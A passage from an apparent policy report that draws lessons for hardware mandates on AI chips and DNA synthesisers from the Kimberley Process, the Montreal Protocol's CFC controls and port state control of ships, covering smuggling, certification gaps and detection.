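Official exports were 365,917 carats in 2012. The scheme allowed them to resume from some areas in 2016, but they had recovered to only 118,044 carats by 2022. Experts Beevor interviewed thought smugglers had taken at most 10% to 20% of the country's diamonds before the suspension. A later industry estimate in Rapaport's *WDC Warns Against Smuggled CAR Diamonds* put their share at about 90% of roughly 330,000 carats a year. Nobody can measure smuggling precisely, but it had clearly overtaken official trade.

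The suspension was not the only cause, since the war drove out many of the established diamond buyers, but it did make their business harder. Licensed buyers used to pay for miners' food and equipment in advance, and they could no longer do so once they had lost their export market. From 2016, parcels from approved areas sometimes waited one to three months for inspection, which encouraged dealers to sell only some of their stones legally. In 2019 the monitors switched to checking photographs after export, but the photographs were often poor and arrived months late.

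The ban may have reduced what armed groups earned from each diamond, since buyers paid less for Central African stones. But the groups could tax other goods at their roadblocks, and many miners moved to gold, which the scheme does not cover. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, based on interviews with miners, traders and officials, concluded that the ban often hurt miners more than armed groups.

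Members lifted the rest of the ban in November 2024. IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* attributes the decision mainly to politics and notes that armed groups still exploited some of the mines. Smuggling continued despite legal exports. *Captured Riches* (Behalal, De Koning and Dukhan, 2025) reports that a 177-carat diamond, one of the largest ever found in the country, vanished in January 2025 with no record of a legal export.

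### Marange and the departure of Global Witness

Under the Kimberley Process, conflict diamonds are rough stones that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields and killed around 200 miners, according to a Global Witness statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global Witness leaves Kimberley Process*. Soldiers then forced adults and children to work in the mines, according to Beevor. Marange diamonds did not meet the definition because the violence came from the government, so Zimbabwe could truthfully certify them as conflict-free.

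Human Rights Watch called for Zimbabwe's suspension from the Kimberley Process but acknowledged that its rules on human rights were only implicit. Zimbabwe instead promised reforms in late 2009, but the army kept control in practice. In November 2011 members approved exports from two companies at Marange.

Global Witness left the following month. It gave three examples of failure, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Kimberley Process left in the lurch over diamond dispute* (2011) and Ford (2011). The scheme had not dealt with conflict diamonds from Ivory Coast, had taken no serious action when Venezuela openly broke the rules, and had not stopped diamonds from fuelling violence and corruption in Zimbabwe. Venezuela had stopped issuing certificates in 2005, and smugglers took much of its production to Guyana. Members never suspended Venezuela, which withdrew voluntarily in 2008.

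Eli Izhakoff, president of the World Diamond Council, an industry body, replied that the system was imperfect but Global Witness could not improve it from outside, according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). Defenders also point out that conflict diamonds have become rare. The scheme put them at under 1% of gems in 2013, according to the news report *Central African Republic banned from international diamonds trade*. Sierra Leone's official exports rose from 77,000 carats in 2000 to 506,000 in 2003, which brought its government money that had previously gone to smugglers and rebels.

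The scheme probably deserves part of the credit for this. But the wars in Sierra Leone and Angola ended in 2002, before it began, and in its 2004 report the scheme also credited the peace agreements. The share of conflict diamonds also depends on the definition, which excludes diamonds from Marange. Since November 2024 the scheme has not classed any diamonds as conflict diamonds, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*.

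### The G7 restrictions on Russian diamonds

The narrow definition caused trouble again when Russia, the world's largest diamond producer, invaded Ukraine. Russian diamonds finance a government, so they are not conflict diamonds, and Russia can block any change to the definition because it is a member. The G7 countries and the EU therefore set up their own restrictions. The EU banned direct imports from Russia on 1 January 2024 and in March extended the ban to Russian diamonds cut in other countries.

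The second ban requires importers to know where a polished stone was mined, which they cannot learn from Kimberley certificates. The G7 promised a system to trace and certify diamonds by September 2024. JCK (2024) reported that the EU originally planned to require a blockchain record for every imported stone over half a carat. The industry was not ready, and the EU postponed the start to March 2025 and then to January 2026, according to National Jeweler (2025).

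The EU closed one gap in March 2025 by requiring certificates for imported rough diamonds to name every country where the stones were mined, even for mixed parcels. Since 1 January 2026, importers of polished diamonds of at least half a carat have also had to supply a statement of origin, according to *EU Import Guidelines* (2025) from AWDC, Antwerp's diamond trade body. Both requirements still depend on what suppliers and foreign governments report. IPIS warns that Russia could in theory send diamonds to the Central African Republic and export them from there with genuine certificates.

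Enforcement was still changing in the second half of 2026. In July the EU imposed sanctions on an exporter founded in May 2022 by former employees of Alrosa, Russia's main diamond company, according to Vesti's *Первая алмазная компания и ряд золотодобытчиков РФ оказались под санкциями ЕС*. In August the United States extended until September 2027 a waiver for stones that had left Russia before the US bans began, according to IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027*.

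On 30 November Russia's finance ministry said that the G7's attempt to check origin had failed, according to RBC's *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов* (2026). Deputy minister Alexei Moiseev said he could not imagine how anyone would check every stone, and that trade was moving to the Gulf states, India and, to some extent, China. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion. In Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026), he also predicts that diamonds will cost more in G7 countries because Russian supply there is limited, which would be true only if the restrictions were keeping a good number of Russian stones out.

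### Would a key inside the chip solve the problem?

Unlike a diamond, a chip can hold a secret key that identifies it. The manufacturer installs the key and records the matching public key, so an inspector can check the chip's signature as in the location tests described earlier. As long as nobody can extract the key, a dealer cannot transfer one chip's certificate to another, and an inspector can still identify each chip in a crate that mixes chips from five countries. The first inspection would expose a swap like the one Congolese officials suspected in Dubai.

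Chips would also be easier to count than diamonds, because only a few factories make advanced chips, while thousands of small-scale miners dig for diamonds over huge areas. A regulator could compare the keys that those factories register with the chips that later respond. Nvidia's count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites was a rough version of this test. The comparison would not reveal chips from a factory outside the regime.

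A key does not make the certifying state honest. Officials could approve a synthesiser with a disabled lock, and every other country's equipment would accept their signature, just as importers accepted certificates from the Republic of the Congo. In SecureDNA, a corrupt national authority could appoint a biosafety officer who granted the wrong laboratory exemptions for dangerous sequences. States worried about this may want to hold the root key, on which all other signatures depend, or refuse to rely on a foreign one.

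Other members could cancel the dishonest state's certificates, but its honest laboratories would then lose their legal supply, as Central African miners did. Digital certificates let members cancel only those of a single officer or company. The UN sanctions on Badica were similarly narrow, and Beevor found that they led the company to improve its checks on suppliers.

Mixing is also still possible before certification. A manufacturer could fit an approved guarantee processor to a synthesiser but leave a second control circuit that bypasses it. A server builder could install certified and uncertified accelerators in one machine and get a certificate for the whole. That certificate would reveal as little about the contents as one for a mixed parcel of diamonds. To prevent this, inspectors would need to examine the complete design and visit factories, including those in countries whose inspectors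 they do not trust.

A key in a device does not mark what the device makes. A virus need not contain any trace of the synthesiser that produced its DNA, and a trained AI model can be copied without a record of the chips that trained it. These products can therefore leave the certification system, as diamonds leave the Kimberley Process once they are polished.

Marange suggests that the specification itself could be flawed. The governments negotiating the rules for proof-checking devices might exempt their own armies and intelligence agencies. A military laboratory could then make a dangerous virus on a certified synthesiser, with a valid signature for every sequence.

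## The Montreal Protocol: trade bans on outsiders and illegal CFC-11 within

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Like the Kimberley Process, it forbids members to trade the covered goods with outsiders, and some economists give this ban much of the credit for bringing countries in. The treaty had 163 members by 1997, and the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* dates universal ratification to 2009. Even so, scientists measuring the air discovered that someone in eastern China was soon making large quantities of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals.

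The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols and insulating foam because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. High in the atmosphere, CFCs release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. A tonne of CFC does the same damage wherever it escapes. A country outside the treaty could therefore benefit from other countries' cuts while undoing them, much as one country's unlocked DNA synthesisers can endanger people everywhere.

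### Terms that made joining easier

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the controlled substances. A hardware mandate could likewise require ratifying states to account for a minimum share of chip production, because ratification by a hundred countries without chip factories would restrict very little of the supply.

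At first, rich countries only had to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), later meetings tightened this until rich countries had to stop almost entirely by the end of 1995.

When the treaty's members tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, the decision binds all of them six months later. They can decide by majority vote, although in practice they look for consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A hardware mandate could use the quicker procedure to update its list of dangerous DNA sequences, so that no single member could block a revision, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

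Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year got an extra ten years, so they did not have to freeze their use until 1999 or end it until 2010. Rich countries could exceed their own production limits by up to 15% to supply them, which reduced the need for new factories in the developing world. But apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined on these terms. India and China, which had nearly 40% of the world's people, said they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

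In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. Rich members promised $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. They added $510 million for the next three years and $540 million for the three after that, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion. Donors and recipients each hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that approves projects, and a vote passes only with a two-thirds majority of each group.

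Phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals was relatively cheap. The World Bank's projects were to eliminate just over 50,000 tonnes of annual use for $250 million, or about $5,000 a tonne. The UN Development Programme's projects cost nearly $8,000 a tonne. Both figures weight each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. A similar fund for synthesisers could pay the difference in price between a certified machine and an uncertified one, and perhaps buy back old machines.

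The donors had good reasons to stay and keep paying. Leaving would have cut their trade in the covered goods with other members, and they had much to gain from a thicker ozone layer. Dutch and American researchers cited by the OECD estimated that, without controls, skin cancer would become four times as common by 2100. Under the rules members agreed in 1992, the increase would peak at about 10% around 2060.

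### What Article 4 bans

Article 4 of the treaty deals with trade with non-parties, and it distinguishes the chemicals themselves from two kinds of product:

| Goods | Examples | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled substances | CFCs, halons for firefighting | Banned imports from 1990 and exports from 1993 |
| Products containing them | Refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols | Agreed on a list that took effect in 1992, with an import ban due within a year |
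| Products made with them but not containing them | Circuit boards, flash-frozen food | Decided in 1993 not to restrict trade |

The protocol's original text, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, barred only developing-country members from exporting CFCs to countries outside the treaty. Rich members could still export, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports from their own consumption. A tonne sold to an outsider would then have counted against the seller's own consumption limit, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. Later amendments banned these exports.

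The treaty gave members five years to decide whether they could also ban products made with CFCs. Its technical panel studied this in 1993. Laboratories could find traces of the chemicals in some goods, but only at great expense. CFCs used to clean circuit boards left no trace. The panel concluded that the cost of testing would far exceed the benefit to the ozone layer. The members dropped the idea but asked the panel to keep it under review.

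A hardware mandate would face this problem with its most important products, DNA and AI models. Customs officers could learn to recognise an uncertified synthesiser and, with more effort, an uncertified accelerator inside a server, but they could not tell which machine had made a piece of DNA or an AI model. A participating state could instead refuse any imported product that lacked a signature from a certified machine. This would shift the burden of proof from officials to importers, but it would not stop someone from copying a model over the internet or smuggling a vial of DNA in a suitcase.

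Members must also discourage exports of CFC-making technology to outsiders, and must not offer new subsidies or loans for such exports. For AI accelerators, the equivalent would be chipmaking equipment.

### The exemption for outsiders that comply

Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, members may still trade with a country that stays out of the protocol if a meeting of the members finds that the country fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to show it. The amended text in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* extends this exemption to exports as well as imports.

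The exemption lets a government that dislikes treaties keep its trade, while giving no advantage to one that stays out to avoid the controls. It also strengthens the legal case for the ban. World trade rules generally require countries to treat similar goods from all World Trade Organization members alike, and a restriction based on a country's conduct is easier to defend than one based on whether it joined a treaty. The OECD found no formal trade dispute over the treaty by 1997.

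A treaty on AI chips would need a clause exempting non-parties that comply with its rules. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips but cannot join UN treaties, so a ban on trade with all non-parties would cut members off from their main supplier. Compliance would be harder to verify than it was for CFCs. A country could submit records of its CFC chemicals and factories, but inspectors would have to examine the chips to confirm that every exported accelerator contains a working lock.

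A country can also be inside the treaty for one chemical and outside it for another, because Article 4 treats it as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. In 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty, but only 116 had ratified the 1990 amendment and 72 the 1992 one, so each new set of controls had to win ratifications again.

The most recent example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. According to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, 163 countries and the European Union have ratified it. Its ban on trade with non-parties does not begin until 2033, so most countries have joined well before the ban takes effect, although some may have joined because they knew it was coming.

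### Did the trade ban bring everyone in?

Barrett's models predict that most agreements will achieve little, but he argued in 1999 that trade measures solved the Montreal Protocol's enforcement problem (cited in Dugoua, 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). A country that stayed out would lose foreign suppliers of CFCs and foreign customers for products containing them. This loss would grow with every new member, which is the tipping effect described earlier.

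The threat was also credible, because members would have wanted to restrict this trade anyway. Without a ban, a company could have moved its CFC factory to a non-participating state and exported the output back, which would have hurt the companies that complied and undone part of the cuts. The OECD found very few cases of such relocation. This fits Barrett's argument, but companies may also have stayed because they saw no future in CFCs.

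The dates when countries joined only partly support the argument. The 1987 text already included the trade ban, but most developing countries joined only after the members agreed on the Multilateral Fund in 1990. India and China could expect huge home markets for refrigerators, so the threat of losing foreign trade was not enough to persuade them to join.

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade ban worked. It made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put the cost of switching far above what it could expect from the fund. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, much of it to the United States and Europe, and it joined the protocol in 1992.

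Electronics factories used CFCs mainly to clean circuit boards, and the finished boards did not contain any. Korea therefore had most to fear from a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, which the members abandoned as unworkable a year after Korea joined. The possibility of such a ban alone seems to have helped persuade Korea to join. A hardware mandate could not rely on the same effect, because governments deciding whether to join would know how hard it is to tell which machine made a product.

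The OECD lists other reasons for joining, such as public concern about ozone and help with new technology, and concludes that nobody can separate their effects. It says the fund brought in India and China, and the trade ban then made joining the best choice for almost every other country. This account fits the dates better than an explanation based on trade alone.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, tried to detect the effect statistically. In the model, membership becomes more attractive over time, and each government decides in every period whether to join. One country's ratification speeds up others' if it makes joining more attractive to them, and slows them down if it makes free-riding more attractive. Wagner estimated the direction and strength of this influence from countries' ratification dates, and Dugoua cites the study to support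 the view that trade measures promoted full participation.

However, ratification dates alone are not enough to explain why ratifications speed up. Cheaper substitutes or a larger fund could also have led many countries to join within a short time, so any conclusion about trade depends on the model's assumptions. A later study, *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024), applied a similar model that lets countries leave as well as join to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. It found that measures that make membership more attractive as more countries join can bring universal participation sooner.

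Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, suggested that participation in the treaty's initial terms might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". That could be true of a promise to halve CFC consumption over a decade, which many rich countries might have done anyway, but it is less convincing for the complete phase-out that followed.

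### Were the substitutes already cheap?

A common explanation for the treaty's success is that companies had already found replacements for CFCs. Some cuts in CFC use were cheap. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, because pump sprays worked as well. Companies could save more by recycling. In October 1986, a year before the treaty, the American manufacturer DuPont announced that, with the right incentives, it could have alternatives to the main CFCs on the market within five years.

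Dugoua tested this explanation by counting patents and scientific articles that mention 14 molecules which experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared them with industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents or articles on the substitutes, and their number was not growing. After 1987, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to the comparison chemicals. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

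Patents on the substitutes rose gradually after the signing, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market, they should have filed a burst of patents immediately. The increase was similar for molecules with no use in consumer appliances, so consumer pressure is an unlikely cause.

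Dugoua concludes that the first targets were modest but binding, and that companies responded with research that made further cuts cheaper. Governments could then agree to a full phase-out they would not have accepted in 1987. On this view, a hardware mandate could start with a narrow rule, such as requiring locks on new synthesisers, and expand as the locks became cheaper and more reliable.

Producers can also come to support a treaty once they have something new to sell. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, note that DuPont and its competitors may have preferred universal membership once the market for substitutes was large enough to make them more profitable than CFCs. Makers of certified chips would have a similar interest in a worldwide rule that kept uncertified competitors out, though Nvidia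 has so far opposed such controls.

The comparison with CFCs is too favourable to hardware in one important way. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, and some companies saved money by switching. Texas Instruments, for example, cut its annual cleaning costs by more than $300,000 when it redesigned its electronics production. A proof-checking device is designed to do less than an unlocked one, and research that makes the lock cheaper will not remove that limitation.

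### Smuggling between members

In the 1990s a large black market in CFCs developed, mostly between countries that belonged to the treaty. After rich countries stopped production at the end of 1995, people there still owned millions of refrigerators and car air conditioners that needed refilling, and the legal alternatives cost more. Developing countries could legally make CFCs until 2010, and Russia kept making them in violation of its obligations.

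The OECD put the illegal trade at 20,000 tonnes a year and repeated The Economist's remark that for a time only cocaine had been worth more on the streets of Miami. Nobody can have measured the trade directly, so the figure shows only its rough scale.

Smugglers used the treaty's exemptions. Recycled CFCs did not count towards a country's limits, so a dealer could pass off new CFCs as recycled. A shipment could also enter a rich country in transit to a developing one and never leave. Customs officers had as much trouble detecting this as Norwegian and Japanese officials had with the machines for Leningrad.

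In 1997 the members amended the treaty to require a licence for every import and export of the controlled substances, starting in 2000 or three months after the amendment entered into force, whichever was later. An exporting country could then compare its records with the importer's and find shipments that had left but never arrived. The members also barred any country still making a substance after its deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it, because these might be newly made.

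The licensing system had weaknesses. Exporters did not need the importing country's consent in advance, and the treaty did not make unlicensed trade illegal. The members also rejected a proposal to ban trade with countries that failed to set up licensing. Licences are still compulsory, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. In *HFC Smuggling*, Welch expects the phase-down of HFCs to create its own black market.

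The treaty is lenient with members that break its rules. A committee of ten countries hears each case and looks for a friendly solution. It can recommend help or a warning, and the full membership may be able to suspend a country. The drafters feared that governments would become defensive if they felt they were on trial. Up to 1997, the countries in breach were former communist states, including Russia, Latvia and Lithuania, which reported themselves. Members responded mainly by recommending international aid for them, while Russia restricted its exports. This approach makes sense for a government that lacks the means to comply, but it does little to deal with one that conceals a violation.

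These cases suggest that the concessions that attracted members also made the controls easier to evade. If poor countries had ten extra years to adopt certified synthesisers, manufacturers could legally keep making uncertified ones for them, which would give smugglers a supply. An exemption for second-hand machines would let dealers disguise new ones as used. In 1997 African governments complained that rich countries were sending them old refrigerators that depended on CFCs. The protocol's members recommended controls on this trade but did not require them. Laboratories in rich countries might similarly sell their unlocked synthesisers to countries with later deadlines.

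### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the treaty required all production to end by 2010. About 1.4 million tonnes remained in products in 2008, mostly in foam, and would leak out over decades. As this stock shrank, emissions should have fallen every year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen instead. They used measurements from remote stations, far enough from factories to represent the average air of each hemisphere. In a simplified version of their calculation, annual emissions equal the amount that the atmosphere destroys in a year plus the change in the amount it contains:

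E = B/τ + ΔB

Here E is emissions, B is the mass of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, τ is its average lifetime (57.5 years) and ΔB is the change in B over the year, which is negative while the mass is falling. With no emissions, the mass would fall by 1/57.5, or 1.7%, a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by 0.85% a year, so emissions were replacing about half of what the atmosphere destroyed. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by 0.4% a year.

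In the full model, which treats the hemispheres separately, emissions were about 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. The earlier figure was also unexpected, because scientists had thought emissions would fall during that decade. Either old foam leaked more than they had assumed, or some unreported production had begun before 2012.

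CFC-11's decline could also have slowed because the gas was being destroyed more slowly or because air circulation had changed. The team therefore compared concentrations in the two hemispheres. Most emissions come from the north and take time to spread south, so a rise in emissions should widen the gap. The gap had grown by 50% since 2012, and other long-lived gases showed no change as large or as sustained. Simulations suggested that circulation did contribute, and that emissions might have risen by as little as half the estimated amount. But when the team held emissions constant in the simulations, CFC-11 fell faster than it did in reality.

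Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. In autumn the observatory often receives air from Asia, which carries industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Levels of two of these, HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009. In 2013 CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with them.

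Montzka and colleagues also considered whether the CFC-11 was escaping from old products. Leaks would have had to double as a share of the existing stock in 15 years, which they thought improbable. Demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions first in rich countries, where builders had used most of the CFC-11 foam, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

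### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country emitted the CFC-11. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, an island in southern Japan. When the wind came from a polluted area, the concentration of CFC-11 briefly rose above the background level. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers explain that they ran weather data through computer models to simulate how each plume had travelled, then worked out which emissions on the ground would best account for the readings.

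Eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei. Rigby and colleagues attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China. If air circulation exaggerated the global figure as much as Montzka and colleagues thought possible, eastern China could account for the whole rise. If not, some of the extra gas came from places that monitoring stations could not identify, because large parts of the world have no station close enough to detect emissions on this scale.

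Investigators on the ground identified an industry that was using CFC-11, which the measurements could not do. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. Several said it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. The New York Times also found foam makers using it. These inquiries showed why someone would make CFC-11, but they covered too few companies to establish how much the industry used. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says that Chinese authorities later found and closed some illegal production sites.

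Emissions then dropped quickly. According to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, give or take 1,000, no more than before the rise began. A companion paper on global measurements, also led by Montzka, found worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000. The timing suggests publicity and Chinese enforcement worked, although the measurements alone cannot prove it. Foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking it for decades.

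Article 4, which bans trade with outsiders, played no part in this because China was a member. The decisive factors were independent evidence that the Chinese government could not easily dismiss and the government's willingness to close the factories. A government that had approved the production might have responded differently.

### What would uncertified hardware give off?

CFC-11 was unusually easy to detect. It has no significant natural source and lasts for decades, so illegal emissions add up and spread around the world. Scientists could collect air in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan without China's permission. They could then compare their measurements with decades of earlier ones and with the trend expected under the production ban.

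Detection was still slow and fairly crude. Emissions began to rise around 2013, and Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018. An extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 escaped each year, or about 65,000 tonnes over those five years. A factory responsible for a tenth of the increase would have fallen within the margin of error. This was tolerable because the ozone layer responds to total emissions over many years, but a single order of dangerous DNA could cause harm long before anyone noticed a trend.

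Uncertified hardware emits nothing comparable to CFC-11. An H100 AI accelerator can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A building that uses that much power and produces that much heat is hard to hide from satellites. But certified and uncertified chips produce the same heat, so an observer outside the country might find the data centre without learning whether its chips are certified. A drone is visible and often emits radio signals, but only people nearby can detect it.

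A certified device can identify itself by signing a challenge with its secret key, as in the location tests for AI chips. This signal comes from devices that comply, whereas CFC-11 emissions came from the violation itself. A registered accelerator's failure to respond proves little, and a device that never had a key cannot sign a response at all.

The closest equivalent to emissions from a DNA synthesiser may be purchases of its supplies. Most machines need special chemical building blocks, and unusually large purchases could reveal unregistered production. Similarly, the study of eastern China found raised emissions of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFC-11, which began to fall a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. But anyone could measure carbon tetrachloride in the air, whereas private companies hold the records of DNA chemical sales, and a non-participating state need not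 share them. A laboratory making one virus would also buy very little. Health authorities could detect the virus by testing sewage or travellers, but only after it had begun to infect people.

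## Ship safety rules and flags of convenience

Governments cannot watch merchant ships for most of their working lives, but the ships have to visit ports. Since the 1980s, port authorities have used these visits to enforce safety and pollution treaties, even on ships from countries that never joined the treaties. A participating state could similarly inspect foreign devices that come within its reach.

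A ship is governed by the law of the state where its owner registers it, called the flag state. The flag state enforces safety rules on board and issues the certificates that show the ship meets them, often through a private company. FleetLeaks' *EU Cracks Down on Russia's Shadow Fleet* (2026) describes this authority as exclusive, meaning that other countries generally may not board, detain or divert the ship at sea. A treaty on ship safety would therefore achieve little if owners could register their ships in states that ignored it.

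### Choosing a flag

Owners do not have to use their own country's flag. Many choose a flag of convenience, the flag of a state they have no other connection to, to pay less tax, hire cheaper crews or avoid strict supervision. Registering foreign ships is also a business. A company based in Virginia runs Liberia's registry, which has more than 5,000 ships, and Tuvalu opened one in Singapore in 2004. Eleven Iranian tankers switched to Tuvalu's flag in 2012 to get round a European oil boycott.

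Countries with stricter rules lose ships to flags of convenience and may relax their own rules in response. Norway, for example, created a second register in 1987 to compete with Panama and Liberia. Changing a ship's flag takes only paperwork, whereas an AI company that wanted a more lenient law would have to build or rent a data centre abroad.

No binding international rules govern ship registration. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved guidelines on checking owners and documents in April 2026, according to Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags*. Registries do not have to follow the guidelines.

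### No more favourable treatment

In March 1978 the supertanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and caused a huge oil spill. European governments had just negotiated an agreement on inspecting working conditions aboard ships. IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding* explains that public anger over the spill led the governments to replace that agreement with a broader one covering safety and pollution. Fourteen countries signed the new agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, in January 1982. Its 27 active members are now Canada and most of Europe's coastal states. They suspended Russia in May 2022.

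The Memorandum relies on a state's power over its own ports. Its members apply existing treaties to visiting ships, and they must give "no more favourable treatment" to ships whose flag state has not joined the relevant treaty, according to the text in Tractatenblad (1996), the Dutch treaty series. Ship Inspection's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” rule?* gives the example of the limits on ships' air pollution in Annex VI to the MARPOL pollution convention. A ship whose flag state never accepted Annex VI must still meet its requirements to pass inspection.

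This rule removes much of the advantage of free-riding. A government can stay out of a treaty, but its shipowners gain nothing from its absence when they trade with participating ports. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, the rule does not penalise a ship that meets the standards because its government stayed out. It also needs no minimum number of members, although a port that was alone in inspecting strictly might lose traffic to its neighbours. Members can enforce only treaties that their own states have accepted, so a participating state could not use such a rule to impose a device standard that it did not apply at home.

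### From risk profile to refusal of access

The Paris Memorandum's members share a database of ships and inspections. It gives each ship a risk profile based on its type, age, flag, operator, certifying company and past inspections. Members inspect riskier ships more often. They must inspect every "Priority I" ship that calls at their ports. A ship usually gets this status because it is overdue for inspection or has had a serious incident such as a collision.

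An officer first checks the ship's certificates and general condition. If this check gives "clear grounds" to suspect that the ship, its equipment or its crew does not meet the required standards, the officer inspects the ship in more detail, as Compendium Coast and Sea (2018) describes. Fire safety accounts for about 17% of the faults that officers find, more than any other category.

The officer can order the crew to correct minor faults by a set date. If a fault makes the ship clearly unsafe, the officer detains it until the owner repairs it, or lets it sail to an agreed repair yard. The owner loses income while the ship is idle.

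Members can also ban a ship from all their ports. They did so 45 times between 2023 and 2025, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 33 cases the ship had been detained repeatedly, in 11 it never arrived at the repair yard, and in one it left port while detained.

Finally, the Memorandum's secretariat publishes White, Grey and Black Lists of flags based on three years of inspections. It treats a detention rate of 7% as acceptable and allows for chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed

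0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

To be on the White List, a flag must have fewer detentions than the figure obtained by subtracting the last two terms instead of adding them. Cameroon had 138 inspections, so its upper limit was 9.7 + 0.5 + 4.9, or about 15 detentions, but it had 44.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
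| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Panama and Sierra Leone have almost the same detention rate but are on different lists, because Sierra Leone's 172 inspections are too few to show that its true rate is below 7%. The White List standard is also fairly lenient, since Panama meets it with a rate well above the average of about 4%.

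The three largest flags of convenience, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, are all on the White List. A ship can qualify as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag is on that list and the flag state has undergone an IMO audit. A registry with many customers who use European ports therefore has a commercial reason to turn away bad ships.

The Paris MoU also ranks the companies that certify ships for flag states. Between 2023 and 2025, the Norwegian company DNV shared responsibility for faults in 26 detentions out of 18,350 inspections. Certifiers too small to list separately shared responsibility in a combined 35 detentions out of 342 inspections. Participating states could similarly rank the foreign bodies that certify proof-checking devices, and inspect more of the devices approved by those with poor records.

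### Are ships safer?

In 2025 members carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 9,879 of them and detained ships 688 times (4.18% of inspections). They refused access 19 times, up from 15 in 2024. The detention rate was about 3.9% in 2016 and 2017, fell to just under 3% in 2019 and 2020, and has been around 4% since 2022. Officers found an average of 3.1 faults per inspection in 2025, compared with 2.4 in 2021. Part of the latest increase comes from more faults in ballast water handling.

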